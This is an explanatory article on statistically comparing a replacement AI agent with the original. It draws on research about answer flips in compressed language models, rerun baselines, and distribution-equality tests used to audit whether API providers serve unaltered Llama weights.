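Violations may shift to one group of customers. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 tasks come from customers who write in Spanish, and all of B's violations but none of A's occur on those tasks. The violation rate for these customers then rises from 0% to 10%, while the overall rate stays at 1%. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that found a similar effect in image classifiers, where compression made the models more biased without reducing their accuracy.

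The company's safeguards may also depend on where A fails. If staff review every request to close a joint account because A often makes mistakes on them, they might catch 15 of its 20 violations. If B's violations all occur on other requests, the same reviews catch none, and the number that reaches customers rises from 5 to 20.

If all violations are equally harmful and no safeguard depends on where they occur, swapping one set of 20 for another leaves the total harm unchanged. Otherwise, the company can name the groups that matter before the window and require parity in each. Each group needs its own tasks, about 1,200 per agent for a non-inferiority test at a margin of 1 pp. Reading the 40 discordant conversations takes less work and may reveal a group that nobody thought to name, which the company can then test in a new window.

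### Identical scores in published evaluations

Scores that barely move often conceal many changes in individual answers. In Singh's 1,707 comparisons of compressed language models with their originals, the median share of questions that went from right to wrong or back was about five times the median difference in accuracy:

| | All comparisons | Community models | Vendor models |
|---|---|---|---|
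| Median share of questions that changed | 12.0% | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median difference in accuracy | 2.2 pp | 2.6 pp | 0.9 pp |
| Ratio of the medians | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The typical single comparison has a somewhat lower ratio, with a median of 3.85 among those in which accuracy changed at all.

In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. Some answers had still changed in 128 of these, and the median share of changed answers across all 145 was 7.2%. The most extreme case was a set of 198 questions from one MMLU subject, where 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

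The factor of five depends on the size of the test, so it is not a fixed property of compression. If 12% of answers change and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the median difference in accuracy is about 2.3 pp on 100 questions, roughly a fifth of 12%. On 10,000 questions it is about 0.23 pp, roughly a fiftieth. Exact ties are also more likely by chance in small tests, as Singh notes. If 12 answers change at random, six improve and six get worse about 23% of the time.

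The collection records what people published, and Singh warns against using it to estimate how compression behaves in general. A community model is included only if someone submitted both it and its original to a public leaderboard. The vendor evaluated its own models. Some of the changes might also have appeared between two runs of the original.

Even the share of questions that changed between right and wrong misses some changes in behaviour. In a separate experiment, Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points. On average over five pairs of versions, only one of the two was right on 17.7% of problems, but their answers differed on 28.7%. On the remaining 11%, both were usually wrong, which a comparison of right and wrong answers counts as agreement.

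### The dispute over flips

Dutta and colleagues call it a *flip* when an answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They tested six ways of storing a model at lower precision on seven benchmarks. Accuracy usually stayed within 2% of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, and including them would have raised the number of flips on MMLU by 43%.

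Dutta and colleagues also explain why flips nearly cancel on multiple-choice tests. A model's answer changes easily when its two most probable options are close in probability, and they are usually closer when the answer is wrong. Compressing Llama 2 70B to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If the original model were right on 60% of questions, 3.0% of all answers would change from right to wrong, and another 5.3% would start out wrong and change. If those wrong answers changed to one of the other three options at random, a third of them would become right, or 1.8% of all answers. Dutta and colleagues say the actual share is higher because the three options are not equally likely.

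This explanation does not apply to the account rule. A follows the rule in 99% of runs, so for every violation that a random disturbance could remove, there are 99 clean runs where it could cause one.

As evidence that flips matter, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade free-form answers to 80 two-part questions. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10, and its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. When they read the answers themselves, they found that a 4-bit version often ignored instructions, for example by not starting a story with the required sentence. But an 8-bit version of the smaller 13B model scored 0.35 points higher than its original, which they attribute to noise in the grading, while they treat losses of about the same size in the 70B model as degradation. All six 70B versions scored lower, but they were all compared with the same original score, so if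 that score was high by chance, all six would look worse. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that flips are "only a warning" and may not lead to visible degradation in use.

Kübler and colleagues reply that reruns of an unchanged model also produce flips, and that the number of flips is a poor guide to lost accuracy. Two of their 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B both had a flip rate of about 9%, but only one was significantly less accurate than the original. An 8-bit version of the 70B model flipped on just 4.2% of questions, yet lost 0.61 pp of accuracy, with a p-value of about 0.00001. A rule that flags any model with at least 5% flips would have flagged the harmless 8B version and missed the degraded 70B one. (Dutta and colleagues had called 5% "significant" but did not propose it as a threshold for decisions.)

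Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from their direction. If V of N items flip and a share f of the flips are improvements, the score changes by

V × (2f − 1)/N.

In the running example's paired results, 18 of the 2,000 tasks were discordant, and B did better on six of them. V is 18 and f is 1/3, so the share of runs that keep the rule is 0.3 percentage points lower for B.

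Nikolić and colleagues then examined *KL divergence*, a measure of how far a compressed model's next-word probabilities are from the original's. Across 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, versions with larger divergence tended to have lower benchmark scores (rank correlation −0.72). Among the 17 versions closest to the original, divergence still closely tracked the number of flips (0.94), but its correlation with the score was 0.00, so it indicated how much had changed but not whether the change was for the better.

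The correlation of 0.00 is weaker evidence than it looks. Nikolić and colleagues chose the cut-off for the closest versions so that the correlation below it would be non-significant. With 17 models, the 95% confidence interval also runs from about −0.5 to +0.5. Some of them work for ByteShape, which publishes its own compressed models.

### What a rerun baseline settles

If the company runs both agents twice on the same tasks, it can separate a change in behaviour from random variation. Let d_AA be the share of tasks on which two runs of A disagree, d_BB the same for B, and d_AB the share on which a run of A disagrees with a run of B. If the runs are independent, then on average

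d_AB − (d_AA + d_BB)/2 = average of (q_A(x) − q_B(x))².

The right-hand side is zero only if the agents have the same violation probability on every task. All three cases below have a violation rate of 1% for each agent, and the figures are expected numbers of tasks out of 2,000:

| | A against A | B against B | A against B | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent always fails on its own 20 tasks | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
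| The same 40 tasks carry a 50% risk for both | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A always fails on 20 tasks; B has a 50% risk on these and 20 others | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The last row shows why B needs a rerun too. An evaluator who reran only A would attribute all 20 disagreements to the replacement, but half of them come from B's own randomness.

If both systems are rerun, there is a principled null hypothesis about flips, namely that the excess is zero, although Kübler and colleagues argue that none exists. Their data suggest that this hypothesis is false for the 8-bit version that kept its accuracy, because it differed from the original on at least three times as many questions as any rerun of the original did. Unless the 8-bit version is much less repeatable than the original, most of its flips reflect a real change. Dutta and colleagues would then be right that its behaviour changed, even though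 nothing shows that it became less accurate, as Kübler and colleagues point out.

More answers flip between reruns at a higher temperature, because the output is more random. At temperature zero, storing the attention computation in 8 bits flipped 15.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro. At a temperature of 0.3, randomness flipped about 20% of the uncompressed model's answers in each run. A customer whose system already varies that much might not notice the compression.

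The company still needs to compare the violation rates and read the affected conversations to judge whether a change is harmful, because a rerun baseline does not show this.

### Tests for equal output distributions

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole responses instead of verdicts. They wanted to know whether companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models serve the weights Meta released or an altered version. Their test draws several responses to each prompt from both sources and calculates

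(average similarity within the first source) + (average similarity within the second) − 2 × (average similarity between them).

This quantity, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is zero if the distributions are equal. If similarity means that two verdicts match, the discrepancy is twice the excess from the rerun formula. Gao and colleagues instead measure similarity by counting the positions at which two texts have the same character or word fragment. To get a p-value, a user can shuffle the responses between the sources many times and see how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the original.

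In simulations with 25 prompts and ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compression and hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, each one provider's version of one Llama model, in summer 2024. The test flagged 11 of them, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. One flagged version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited providers, and none of its endpoints failed. The paper discloses his role and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

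A provider could detect the repeated prompts and answer them with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore send each prompt to the provider only once. Their test has four steps:

1. Get one response from the provider and 100 from a trusted local copy of the model.
2. Score every response by how unexpected its words are to the local copy.
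3. Record the rank of the provider's score among the 100. If it is higher than 37 of them, the rank is 0.37.
4. Repeat this for 100 prompts and test whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

The prompts can be ordinary user questions, which makes the audit hard to recognise. The method needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a closed model.

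### Too strict for a deliberate replacement

These tests are suited to detecting a change that nobody was supposed to make. If B uses a newer model, the company already knows that its output distribution differs from A's. With 250 responses from each source, Gao and colleagues' test detected swaps between different models 100% of the time, except for swaps within the Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time. Rejecting equality between A and B does not show whether B breaks the account rule more often.

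The tests can also reject equality because of trivial differences. Zhu and colleagues found that one provider's version of Mistral 7B left out the space at the start of each response. The similarity test rejected equality in every trial, but in only 21% of trials after they restored the space. An auditor could allow a small distance between the distributions, as Richter and colleagues' betting test does, but a distance measured in matching characters has no clear relation to harm.

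A failure to reject equality does not establish equality either. Gao and colleagues' test had a power of only 7% against an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B when it compared texts character by character. It therefore fails to reject equality 93% of the time for this changed model, compared with about 95% of the time for an unchanged one. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, no test reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral.

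Zhu and colleagues write that their tests "confirm behavioral equivalence" between copies of a model on two kinds of hardware. They report no significant difference if fewer than half of the repeated trials reject equality. One provider's version of Gemma passes by that standard, although the rank-based test rejected equality in 31% of trials and the similarity test in 43%. At the 5% significance level, a test should reject equality in only about 5% of trials if the models are identical, so these rates are evidence of a difference.

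### Tasks outside the window

Agreement on one set of tasks, even in the full distribution of responses, is not evidence about a different kind of task. Gao and colleagues tested some endpoints on three sets of prompts, and several passed on one set and failed on another:

| Endpoint | Continuing Wikipedia text | Writing code | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Llama 3 8B | Pass | Pass | Fail |
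| Groq, Llama 3.1 8B | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | Pass | Fail | Fail |

This may be partly because the tests had less power on the Wikipedia responses, which were shorter than the others. But an auditor who used only Wikipedia prompts would have found nothing wrong with any of the three.

This limit applies to both violation rates and task-by-task agreement. Suppose no customer in the 2,000 tasks claims to be acting for a relative. A and B could respond identically in every test conversation, yet B might accept such a customer's confirmation where A would require it from the account holder. The company can detect this difference only by adding such conversations to the window.
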